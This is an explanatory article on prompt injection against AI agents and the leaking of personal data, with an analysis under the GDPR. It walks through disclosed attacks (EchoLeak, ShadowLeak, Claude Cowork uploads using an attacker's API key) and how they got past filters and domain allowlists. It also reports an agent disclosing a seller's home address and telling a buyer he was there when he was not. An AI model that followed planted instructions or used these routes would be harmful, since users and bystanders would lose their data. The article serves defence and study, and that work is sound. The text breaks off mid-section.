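# Prompt injection and personal data: how AI agents are diverted from their task and made to leak it

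## Agents, session purposes and personal data

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that takes in text and produces text. The attacker places text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text as an instruction instead of treating it as material to work on. If the model can only chat, the result is usually an odd or embarrassing answer. The attack is more dangerous against an AI agent, a language model that pursues a task in steps by calling tools such as a mailbox, a file store or a web browser. An agent that follows the attacker's text can look up private records and send them out, possibly without the user noticing.

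Security engineers study these leaks by tracing what text reached the model, what the model then fetched, and where the result went. Data protection lawyers look at whose information it was and what its holder had the right to use it for. Both need to understand how an agent works.

### The agent loop

Agents run on the same language models as chatbots, but "in a loop" (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*). The loop consists of the model, which only produces text, and an ordinary program around it, which carries out the actions. For example, a receptionist in a hotel office asks a mail assistant to summarise the unread mail, and the following happens.

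1. The program assembles a text. It contains the hotel's standing rules for the assistant, a description of the available tools (search the mail, open a message, send a message) and the receptionist's request. The program passes all this to the model.
2. The model answers with a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and fills in its settings. Here the call asks for the unread messages.
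3. The program carries out the call and adds the output, in this case the messages themselves, to the end of the text.
4. The model receives the whole text again, now longer, and produces either another call or the finished summary.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model produces an answer instead of a call. The growing text is the context window, and it is the model's only input at each step. It contains the hotel's rules, the receptionist's request and a stranger's message, one after another. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes everything as "glued together into a sequence of tokens" (the word fragments that a model processes). The model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

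A business agent may take in much more than email. *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists customer records, transaction logs, session history and directory data among the inputs that a single agent routinely combines.

### Direct and indirect injection

The term "prompt injection" is older than most agents. On 13 May 2022, a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, were vulnerable to something like a "prompt-injection attack". Willison credits that post with coining the term. In September, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, prompted to translate a sentence, instead followed an instruction within the sentence to drop the translation and print a taunt.

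Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the same name a day later, by analogy with SQL injection. SQL injection is an old attack on websites that build database commands by joining their own text to whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types a fragment of a command can get the database to run it. Developers were building GPT-3 prompts in the same way. Databases have a good remedy, the parameterised query, which keeps the command and the visitor's data separate. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but by April 2023 had come to think it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on their current architecture.

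In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who is usually trying to get round the operator's restrictions or read the hidden instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the model will read while it works for an honest user. The paper demonstrates the attack on the GPT-4-based Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built for the study. When Bing's sidebar in the Edge browser read a web page, text invisible to human visitors could steer it.

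An attacker can e-mail instructions to an agent instead of waiting for it to visit a web page. Greshake and colleagues listed e-mail as an active way to deliver an attack. In February 2023, they also described a scenario that could become possible, in which a personal assistant reads mail containing instructions, opens personal data and sends mail accordingly.

The difference between direct and indirect prompt injection matters in practice because an operator can ban a customer who types attacks into its product, but an indirect attacker never opens an account. Everyday usage has blurred the difference, and Willison complains that many people now take "prompt injection" to mean only the direct kind.

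### One message in the mailbox

Suppose one of the hotel's unread messages comes from such an attacker and instructs the assistant to find a passport scan in the mailbox and send it to an outside address. If the model follows the instructions, it produces a search call, the program runs it, and a guest's passport scan is added to the context window. The model then produces a send call, and the program emails the scan. The assistant has permission to make both calls.

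The session purpose is what the receptionist asked for, within the limits the hotel has set. In this case, it is a summary of the unread mail. A diversion occurs when an agent pursues a planted goal instead of the session purpose or alongside it. Diversion is harder to detect when the agent pursues both, because the receptionist still gets a good summary. Exfiltration is the transfer of the scan to someone with no right to it.

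The receptionist is the user here, and the hotel is the operator because it chose the assistant, wrote the standing rules and connected the mailbox. The model provider is the company that trained the model. It commonly runs the model on its own servers, so the text of the mail passes through them. The other parties are the attacker and the people whose data are in the mailbox, including guests who mailed in their passports, colleagues, and anyone who ever wrote to the front desk. The last group takes no part in the session and has no say in what the assistant may open.

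The attacker controls very little. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025), a paper on agents that operate phones, assumes an attacker who has no special privileges on the device and can only place text in carriers such as emails and web pages. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly assumes an attacker who writes content that the agent will read, but cannot touch the user's instructions, the agent's tools and permissions, or the private data. The attacker also doesn't need to know what is in the mailbox. Greshake and colleagues had already observed that stating a goal might be enough, since the model can work out the steps. In the hotel example, the attacker doesn't need to know which guest's passport is there or what the file is called.

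The danger comes mostly from what the agent can do. Willison reduces it to three conditions, which together he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker has no way to reach the agent, and without external communication the stolen data can't get out. The hotel's assistant meets all three conditions through its mailbox alone, which holds private data, receives text from anyone who knows the address, and can send messages.

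This kind of hole is common. By June 2025, Willison had listed more than a dozen systems in which researchers had found one, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot. In one case, the connector that links agents to the code-hosting site GitHub met all three conditions because it could read public reports that anyone may file, open private code, and publish changes. Vendors fixed almost all of these holes promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave, but users who combine tools from several vendors have nobody to do this for them.

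The trifecta is a test for data theft, but a diverted agent can do other harm without meeting all three conditions. For example, an assistant that cannot send anything can still delete the booking confirmations.

### A leak without an attacker

An agent can also leak personal data without being attacked. In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Meta's new personal agent, Muse, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address, Sataua reports. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse used Robb's account to tell the buyer that Robb was there, but he was not and did not know about the deal.

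How the address got out is partly in dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, states that Robb had entered the address as the pickup location. When Muse offered him a choice between "Allow One Time" and "Allow Always" on Marketplace, he chose "Allow Always", expecting that it would still ask him before accepting an offer. That choice let Muse answer all later messages with the information he had provided. Muse later generated an explanation that it had wrongly treated the pickup location and the approval of automatic replies as permission to give out the address. This fits the facts, though a model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence. David Singleton of Meta responded that in similar reports Muse had turned out to be following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission.

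Robb told Muse to stop giving out the address and asked friends to test it. By his account, five of them still got it, so a single misread setting does not explain everything.

According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta designed Muse to ask for approval before sensitive actions but carry out lower-risk ones once the user had authorised them, partly because people who must approve every small step start approving by reflex. A home address seems to have been sent out under the standing approval for lower-risk actions.

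All three conditions of the trifecta were present: Muse held the address, read messages from strangers and could reply to them. But the buyer planted nothing. He wanted a keyboard, and Muse was pursuing its session purpose, selling one, with poor judgement about what a buyer should learn and when. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would have found none in the conversation. (A burglar who knew of the habit would not have needed an injection either. Offering to buy the keyboard would have done.)

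*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), makes a comparable division. It lists prompt injection among the threats from unauthorised processing, and lists weak policies on what an agent may access and weak control over its reasoning among the threats from authorised processing. The Muse leak looks like it belongs in the second group, although the guidance does not cover household use of agents.

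### Session purpose and legal purpose

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This includes passport scans, home addresses and most of an ordinary mailbox. Processing means almost anything done with such data, including reading it. The controller is the party that determines the purposes and means of processing, which *Spotlight on agentic AI*, an article by the law firm Bristows, calls the "how and why". A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The hotel is the controller for its guests' passports, and the model provider will normally be a processor if it uses the mail only to run the assistant.

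Bristows asks who the controller is when the agent itself decides on the purposes and means of processing. *Data protection and privacy risks*, from the ICO, the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, states that agents are not legal entities and that the organisations that use them remain responsible.

Article 5 of the GDPR, which *EU-Agent-Bench (2025)* reproduces for its tests of illegal behaviour by agents, requires controllers to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and forbids later using them in ways incompatible with those purposes (purpose limitation). It also limits processing to the personal data that the purpose requires (data minimisation). The ICO concludes that an organisation should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful some day.

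In these principles, "purpose" means the legal purpose for which the controller collected the data, not the session purpose. The receptionist sets the session purpose in one sentence, and it expires with the task. The hotel set the legal purpose when it asked guests for their passports, for example to register them as the law requires, and that purpose still applies to the scans no matter who opens them or for what task. As the AEPD points out, one agent can serve several processing operations. A single session may therefore use data that the controller collected for quite different reasons. *Regulating AI Agents (2026)* adds that it becomes hard to specify in advance which personal data agents will process, or why.

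The passport theft violates both purposes, since sending a scan to a stranger serves neither the summary nor guest registration. An agent can also violate one purpose while serving the other. Suppose the hotel's marketing manager asks the assistant for a list of guests with birthdays next month, to send them an offer, and the assistant takes the dates of birth from the passport scans. No attacker has diverted the assistant from its task, but data that guests provided for registration is now used for advertising, which is hard to reconcile with purpose limitation. The ICO warns that an agent pursuing an objective set by a human may repurpose information collected for something else.

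The experiments of Wang and colleagues show the reverse case. A user asks an agent to help choose among three products or services, and the agent may consult the user's stored needs and preferences. The seller of one option plants text in its own material that tells the agent to keep that option prominent, tie it to the user's needs and offer follow-up help with it. GPT-5 acted as the assistant, and six language models, including GPT-5, took turns as the user. The planted text raised the share of sessions in which the user accepted the seller's option by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments. The seller's purpose replaced the session purpose, which was to advise the user in the user's interest. But the agent still used the preferences for personal recommendations, as intended, and the seller never saw them. On its face, the purpose of the processing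 has therefore not changed, although the processing may still be unlawful because Article 5 also requires fairness.

Keeping an agent to its session purpose therefore solves only part of the legal problem. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents (2026)* describes a mechanism that turns the user's current request into a short-lived certificate and withholds any tool whose effect the request does not justify. A request to summarize unread mail does not justify sending anything, so the agent should be unable to send the passport. The birthday list would probably still be allowed, and the paper states that a certificate does not prove that every later use of the data "satisfies a privacy purpose".

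## Why a model follows instructions planted in its data

A language model has no separate input for commands, so it processes the attacker's email the same way as the hotel's rules and the receptionist's request.

### Inside one step of the loop

Before the program hands the text back to the model, it wraps each part in role tags, markers that show where it came from. Many current agents use five roles: the system (the operator's rules), the user, the model's own reasoning, its replies, and the output of tools. Developers train models to rank these roles, putting the operator's rules above the user's request and treating tool output, including the attacker's email, as information rather than instructions.

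The model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, by looking it up in a single table. The word "send" therefore gets the same embedding in the hotel's rules as in the attacker's message. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that the embedding does not record where the word came from.

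The numbers then pass through the layers of the network. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates the numbers at a position by adding up contributions from the text so far. At the point where the model is about to choose its next action, the sum has two parts:

update = Σ (weight × content) over trusted tokens + Σ (weight × content) over untrusted tokens

Training can give the second part little influence on the model's actions, but the model still has to use that part, because a summary of an email has to draw on the email. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the output tokens form a call to the send tool, the program sends the message.

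The model processes role tags in the same calculation as the rest of the text. The tags are evidence about who is speaking, and the model has to infer how much authority a passage has from them and from everything else in the text.

### Why the SQL repair does not carry over

A database does not have to infer which part of its input is the command, because the developer can decide that when writing the query. Suppose a visitor to the hotel's website types a surname into a search box. With a parameterised query, the database receives the command with a gap in it and, separately, the surname as a value to fill the gap. The database only compares whatever the visitor types with the stored surnames.

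In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns security engineers not to expect the remedy for SQL injection to work for language models. A model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data, because inside it there is "only ever 'next token'". Tags, training and detectors all try to add that distinction. David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models "inherently confusable". Researchers still dispute how far training can get models to separate instructions from data.

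Pant and colleagues put the problem in mathematical form. Take some internal representation in the model and ask whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, when both are equally likely. Even the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation lie. It is 0 if they are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, for example, the best guesser is wrong 5% of the time. For the embeddings, some overlap is certain, because instructions and data use the same words. For the later layers, where context has changed the numbers, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not prove it. The result therefore doesn't show that the error has to be large. It also doesn't apply to designs that separate the two kinds of text by construction, or that leave the decision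 about tool calls to a program outside the model.

Even perfect labels would not fully solve the problem. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing an instruction to send a finished report to a certain address. If the user wants a summary, the instruction is part of the material to summarize. If the user tells the agent to carry out the document's instructions, it is a legitimate command. A surname typed into a search box never has to be treated as a command, but people use agents so that incoming text will lead to action. When a guest emails to move a booking, the receptionist may well want the assistant to deal with it, even though the email comes from an untrusted source.

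### Authority without a right to it

For this reason, Wang and colleagues describe the failure as a mismatch of authority. In their account, the agent consults external content to complete a user's task, and an attacker controls part of that content. The failure occurs when the attacker's part affects the agent's reasoning, plans or actions as though its author had the right to give orders. A web page's author has the right to decide what the page contains, and a tool provider has the right to return data, but neither has the right to redefine the user's task.

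In the hotel example, the task is to summarize the unread mail, which is the external content, and the attacker controls one message. That message may properly influence the summary, since a good summary would mention that a stranger had asked for a passport scan, but the assistant fails once it starts looking for the scan.

This account covers web pages, tool output and stored memories, and requires no knowledge of the model's internals. It does not explain why a model would give a stranger's email such authority when the tags mark it as tool output.

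### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell propose in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models identify who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds. On this account, a model gives a planted command the user's authority if it sounds like a user's request, regardless of how it is tagged. If so, training models to rank roles gives attackers a reason to imitate the higher-ranked ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes attacks that try to bypass this ranking from those that exploit it by posing as the user.

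To test the idea, Ye and colleagues needed to measure which role a model internally assigns to a passage. In ordinary conversations, tags and style agree, so a measure trained on conversations could not separate their effects. For each model, the researchers instead took 250 passages of neutral web text and put every passage into each of the five kinds of tag. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the tag from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes at each position. Since the words were the same in all five versions, the probe could learn only how the tags affected the hidden states. For any token, the probe gives a probability for each role, and the researchers call the probability of the user role "Userness".

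The probe also responded to style. Ye and colleagues tried it on a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning scored 85% for the reasoning role with correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% when the researchers put the whole conversation in user tags.

For agents, the most important case is text that sounds like a user but arrives in tool tags. The researchers tested this with 200 real conversations on four models of roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters. In the correct tags, the users' messages had an average Userness of between 84% and 99.7%, depending on the model. In tool tags, the average for the same messages should have dropped to nearly zero, but it was still between 76% and 88%, and the score for the tool role never reached 20%.

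Position is also a cue. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of a sequence scored close to 100% for the system role, but a genuine system prompt scored about 5% when it appeared 100 tokens later.

Ye and colleagues then tested whether such confusion leads to data theft. They asked an agent to summarise a web page. The agent could run commands on a computer, and its workspace contained a file of secrets. They altered copies of 100 Wikipedia pages to include an instruction to upload the file. They counted an attack as successful if the agent tried to upload the file, even if the upload failed. The instruction alone succeeded in 26% of attempts on gpt-oss-20b and in 0% to 2% on the other models. When the planted text also imitated the model's own reasoning, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70% on every model tested.

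The imitation seems to work because of its style. In a parallel test on chat requests, the researchers had another model reword the forged reasoning to remove its characteristic style but keep its argument, and the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications also worked about as well as plausible ones.

Another experiment used no forged reasoning. The researchers placed one fixed command to upload the file in 212 different frames, short surrounding texts that presented it as coming from the user, a tool, the model or nobody in particular. They planted these in ten Wikipedia articles, made 1,000 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, and measured the Userness of the command but not of the frame. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest. Userness still predicted success after the researchers controlled for the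 role that the frame claimed.

This is good evidence that perceived role matters, but a frame could also influence the model in other ways. The experiment also used only one fairly small model, which had already proved the weakest against ordinary injections. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) ran an exploratory test of similar probes on a Qwen and a Gemma model, with uneven results. The probes' AUROC scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.63 to 0.82.

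There is also evidence that models distinguish instructions from data internally better than their behaviour suggests. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) separately varied a sentence's role (instruction or data) and its format, for example by adding quotation marks. A probe on the hidden states distinguished the two roles with an AUROC of about 0.92, even when the pairing of role and format was reversed between training and test. Format alone gave 0.51, which is close to chance.

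*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) examined users' attacks on a customer-service chatbot. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model, early layers already carried the information that an attack was present, but interventions before layer 19 had almost no effect on whether the model complied. A model can apparently detect an attack and comply anyway. Ye and colleagues hold that models misperceive roles rather than disobey the ranking among them, but the failure looks more like a mixture of both.

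### Position, wording and turn budget

However convincing it sounds, a planted instruction has no effect unless the agent reads it. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, studied how much depends on where the text sits. The study used 20 office scenarios, such as looking up the week's meetings or summarising a financial report, each with a planned sequence of three tools. Rashidi added the planted text to the output of one tool call at a time. An attack succeeded if the attacker's target, for example an email address, appeared in an action such as sending mail. GPT-4o-mini, an older small model from OpenAI, gave these results:

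| Tool call with the planted text | Agent reached it | Agent followed it | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18 of 20 | 12 | 60% |
| 2nd | 7 of 20 | 4 | 20% |
| 3rd | 7 of 20 | 2 | 10% |
| 4th | 4 of 20 | 0 | 0% |
| 5th | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0% |

Most of the decline comes from agents that finished before reaching the planted instruction. An agent asked about this week's meetings needed only the calendar, so it never saw an instruction planted in the contact list. Results for the fourth and fifth positions are not very informative because no scenario needed more than three tools.

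Among the agents that reached the text, the share that followed it also fell, from 67% to 57% to 29% over the first three positions. Rashidi suggests that the harmless results an agent has already read may keep it focused on its task. With only seven cases at each of the later positions, the fall could also be due to chance. *ToolHazard* (2026) likewise found that attacks worked better when the agent read them early, although within a single tool response, attacks in later fields worked better.

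The late position of planted text offers little protection when the task requires the agent to read that far. In the file scenarios, the agent generally had to find a document before opening it, and text planted at the second call succeeded in three cases out of four. The hotel's assistant is in a similar situation, since it can't summarise the unread mail without reading all of it.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, followed none of the planted instructions at any position, but this was only partly because it resisted them. When the instructions were at the first position, the model called no tools in 9 of the 20 scenarios and so never saw them. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and did not follow the instructions.

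Rashidi also varied the wording, again with GPT-4o-mini and with the text at the first position. A plain request succeeded in 25% of scenarios, one that claimed to help the user in 55%, one that claimed authority in 60%, and one that assigned the agent a new role in 75%. Rashidi compared each of the other wordings with the claim of authority and found no statistically significant difference (the lowest p-value was 0.054, for the plain request). But wording probably does matter, because the same test gives a p-value of about 0.004 when it compares the new role with the plain request (15 successes against 5).

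The turn budget, the number of steps the agent may take, made almost no difference to how often attacks succeeded. With limits of three, five and seven turns, the success rate at the first position was 60%, 60% and 65%, and the rates at the second and third positions did not change. A typical successful attack took the agent only two steps, so a limit of three was enough.

### Three forms of diversion

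Planted text that an agent follows can replace the user's task, add a hidden task to it, or change its details. Whether the user has a chance of noticing depends largely on which of these happens.

If the attacker replaces the task, the assistant sends off the passport scan and never writes the summary. The receptionist will notice that something is wrong but may think it's a malfunction, and by then the scan may already have been sent. Chang and colleagues place in this category an attack on the coding agent Devin, in which text on two web pages caused it to make its files available on the public internet instead of doing the work its user had requested.

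If the attacker adds a hidden task, the receptionist still gets the summary and has no reason to be suspicious. To notice the extra steps, someone would have to check a log of the agent's actions or perhaps the folder of sent mail. According to Chang and colleagues, this happened in the GitHub attack described earlier, where the agent dealt with the public report as its user had asked and published private data in the process.

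In an altered task, the agent takes the steps that the user expects, but with the wrong details. It pays an invoice into the attacker's account, or reports a total of $50 when the invoice says $500. The same method can leak data. If the user asks the agent to send a report to a supervisor, planted text can make the agent add the attacker as a second recipient. The supervisor still gets the report, and checking only which tools the agent used won't reveal the leak, because the agent sent a single email, as expected.

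A user can catch a wrong account number or an extra recipient if the agent shows these details before acting and the user reads them. A false total is harder to catch because the user would have to open the invoice, the work the agent was supposed to save them. The slanted product advice in Wang and colleagues' experiments is harder still to detect, since the recommended product may be a reasonable choice and everything the agent says about it may be true.

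Models may also be more likely to follow planted instructions that stay close to the user's task. Chang and colleagues took 40 cases from AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for agents that handle untrusted data. GPT-5.6-Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, resisted all 40. The researchers then had another model rewrite the cases so that the planted instruction stayed on the user's topic, depended on a condition, and changed only the content of the agent's actions or answer. Of the new attacks, 17.5% succeeded. All three properties changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

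## How a diverted agent reaches personal data and sends it out

An agent that follows planted text must still find data worth stealing and send it to the attacker. It does both with access and tools that the operator set up for ordinary work.

### What the agent can reach

Some personal data is in the context window before the attack begins. In the hotel example, this includes the other unread messages and anything the program loaded at the start, such as the receptionist's name. The agent only has to copy this data to leak it, with no extra search, so its search log contains nothing unusual.

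The agent can also fetch more data, because it works with the user's permissions. It can find a three-year-old passport scan with one search, and the mail system can't distinguish that search from one the receptionist wanted. In this case the log does contain a clue, because summarising new mail doesn't require old passport scans.

Many assistants also keep notes about the user between sessions or can search past conversations. An assistant may therefore have access to a user's employer, home town or medical history during a task that requires none of it, such as looking up a café's opening hours.

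An agent can usually reach far more data than a session needs, because permissions are set for the user's account and not for each request. Once a user connects a mailbox, the agent has access to all of it in every later session. The receptionist's summary might need thirty messages out of thirty thousand. Operators have a reason to grant such broad access, since they don't know what the user will ask next, and an assistant that had to request each folder separately would be tiresome to use. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, draws on the user's mailbox, cloud storage, Office files, internal websites and Teams chats, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

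Advice to users doesn't solve the problem. When Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work, it told users to avoid giving the agent access to sensitive local files. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* points out that Anthropic also encouraged them to let Cowork organise their desktops. Few people could follow both pieces of advice without first sorting the files themselves.

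### Link and image addresses

A web address can carry data as well as point to a page. When a browser opens an address, it sends the server any extra text attached to the address, and servers normally log the addresses visitors request. A weather site uses the extra text to learn which town a visitor wants, and an attacker can use it in the same way to receive a passport number.

Even an agent that can only write answers can leak data this way. Chat programs display the model's text as a formatted page with working links and images. If the agent writes a link to the attacker's site with the passport number in the address, clicking the link sends the attacker the number. If the agent puts the number in an image's address instead, the browser sends it without a click, because it requests the image as soon as it displays the answer. Willison describes image addresses as a common form of exfiltration.

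These requests come from the user's own browser, so a company that records its employees' web traffic might find them. But encryption hides everything except the site's name unless the company decrypts the traffic.

Researchers at Aim Security used an image address in EchoLeak, their attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack started with an email from outside the victim's company. The email got past Microsoft's classifiers, which were meant to catch injections before they reached the model. It was written as instructions to its human recipient and never mentioned an AI. It was also long and covered many everyday office topics. Before answering a question, Copilot retrieves passages that seem relevant, and the researchers expected it to split a long email into pieces, each of which could match a different question.

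The user then asked Copilot an ordinary question, such as one about the company's leave policy. Copilot retrieved part of the attacker's email along with internal material. The model followed the planted text, picked out the most sensitive information already in its context, and wrote it into the address of an image. According to Ravia, the attack exposed the whole chat history, everything Copilot had fetched for the user, and details loaded in advance, such as names.

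Two safeguards stood between that image and the attacker:

1. Copilot deleted links and images that pointed to outside sites. The filter did not recognise some less common ways of writing them, so the image stayed in the answer.
2. The Copilot web page let the browser load images only from a list of approved domains, most of them Microsoft's. The researchers found a Teams address on an approved domain that would fetch any other address on request. The browser contacted Teams, Teams contacted the attacker's server, and the data arrived with the request.

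An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, instead of Teams, and the user had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. The Teams version was what security researchers call a zero-click attack, meaning the victim only has to use the product normally. The planted text also included an instruction not to mention the email, so nothing in the answer showed the user that the email was involved. In the company's web log, the request would have looked like ordinary browser traffic to Teams.

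Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft said in its disclosure that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and that customers did not have to do anything, SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports. A later case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), calls this the first known case of a prompt injection being "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system, though the only known theft was the researchers' own demonstration. Ravia's more careful claim to a first rests on the fact that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at the malicious content or could take only certain data.

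### Pages the agent opens

Many agents have their own browser and can open the attacker's address without using the user's browser. A search query can also carry private data out, but the attacker receives it only if they can see queries sent to the search service.

If the agent runs on the provider's servers, its page visits start there and don't appear in the network logs of the user's company. The provider may have a record of each tool call, and the attacker's server has the address the agent visited. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack of this kind on Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect Deep Research to Gmail, as Radware did in its test.

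The test mailbox received an email that looked like routine business about a company restructuring. Its instructions to the agent could be invisible to a human reader, for instance as white text on a white background. The instructions were to find an employee's full name and address in the mailbox, add them to the URL of a page on the attacker's site, which appeared to be a staff records site, and open that page.

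The user asked the agent to research the day's emails for information about the process for a new employee. The agent read the attacker's email, took the name and address from a genuine message about personnel, and opened the page. Nobody clicked on anything, and ChatGPT showed no sign of the visit.

The attack took the researchers several rounds to develop. The agent refused a plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address, even when they disguised it as a user's request. When they gave it a suspicious URL, it searched for the URL on the web instead of opening it. The researchers asked the agent what tools it had and read the parts of its reasoning that ChatGPT displayed, which helped them see where each attempt had failed. Their final version had the agent encode the name and address as a string of seemingly meaningless characters before adding them to the URL. Radware believes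 that later checks then treated the data as a harmless string. The attack then worked every time in repeated tests, though Radware does not say how many it ran.

Encoding also makes such a leak harder to find afterwards, because a company that searches its records for a customer's name will miss its encoded form. In this case, OpenAI held the records.

Chat products often restrict the sites they load images from, but Radware's researchers found no such restriction on the addresses Deep Research could open, so their attack did not need a relay like the one EchoLeak used in Teams. They reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling them, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September.

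### Messages and files written by tools

An agent that can send mail can leak data without hiding it in a web address. It can attach the passport scan to a message, as the hotel's assistant did, or copy the attacker on a message the user wanted to send. An agent can also write the data into a file or web page that outsiders can read, which is how private code was leaked from GitHub in the attack Willison described.

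This route is the easiest to investigate. An email normally leaves a copy in the sent folder and an entry in the mail server's log with the recipient and time. A published file has a history of changes. But these records help only after the data has leaked, and only if someone has a reason to check them.

Requiring the user to approve each message could interrupt the theft, but *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security firm PromptArmor, found that Microsoft's agent approved some of its own messages. Copilot Cowork has the user's Microsoft permissions, and planted text could make it leak files through emails and Teams messages that went out automatically. The files in the demonstration contained financial and personal data. PromptArmor reports a high success rate even when the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, one of Anthropic's larger models.

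### Uploads through a trusted service

Some operators limit which sites an agent can contact. Claude Cowork runs its commands in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own. By default, this machine can reach only a short list of domains, so an attempt to send a file to any other server fails.

One of the permitted domains belongs to Anthropic's API, the service through which other programs use Claude. Willison (2026) explains in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the API accepts file uploads from anyone with an account. It identifies the account by its key, a long password sent with each request. If the agent uploads a file with the attacker's key, the file goes to a permitted domain but ends up in the attacker's storage.

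PromptArmor demonstrated this in January 2026, two days after Cowork's release. The attack ran as follows:

1. The user connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents, including appraisals and loan estimates.
2. The user uploaded a Word document of the kind that people share on online forums. It claimed to be a "skill", a file that teaches Claude how to do a particular sort of task. The planted instructions were in tiny white letters on a white background.
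3. The user asked Cowork to analyse the files with the help of the skill.
4. Cowork read the skill, followed the hidden text, and ran a command that uploaded the largest file it could find, using the attacker's key.
5. The attacker opened the file, a loan estimate with financial figures and partial Social Security numbers, and could ask Claude questions about it.

Cowork never asked for approval. But the attack required more of the victim than EchoLeak or ShadowLeak, which began with an unsolicited email, because this user had to get the malicious document and give it to Cowork. PromptArmor notes that an ordinary document or a web page could carry the same text. Putting it in a skill, though, makes it harder for the model to tell which instructions are malicious, because the user wants the agent to follow the others in the file.

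The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model. In another test, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 leaked customer records in the same way after a user uploaded a malicious guide while building software.

In a network log, the theft appears as a connection from Anthropic's agent to Anthropic's API. Only the API key inside the request shows that the file went to a stranger's account, and a log of domains doesn't include keys. The clearest trace was in Cowork, where a user could expand the entry for the command and read it. Anthropic had asked users to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison objected that this was unfair to people who don't program, and it's hard to see how someone in an estate agent's office would recognise an upload to the wrong API account.

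Anthropic had known about this route for months, because the security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported using it against Claude's chat product. *Claude Pirate*, on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how planted text made Claude save the user's last conversation to a file and upload it. According to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Turn Claude AI Into Data Thief With New Attack*, Anthropic first classed his report as a model safety issue outside its vulnerability reporting programme, then accepted it as a valid security issue on 30 October 2025. PromptArmor found that Cowork still had the vulnerability. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic then acknowledged the risk and began updating the virtual machine.

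### Spelling out a name with links

A stricter rule limits the exact addresses an agent may open, so that it can't write data into them. Anthropic applied such a rule to the tool that Claude's ordinary chat product used to read web pages. Claude could open an address only if the user had typed it or Claude's search tool had returned it. If planted text told Claude to add the user's name to an address and open the result, ordinary code would block the request, even if Claude tried to follow the instruction.

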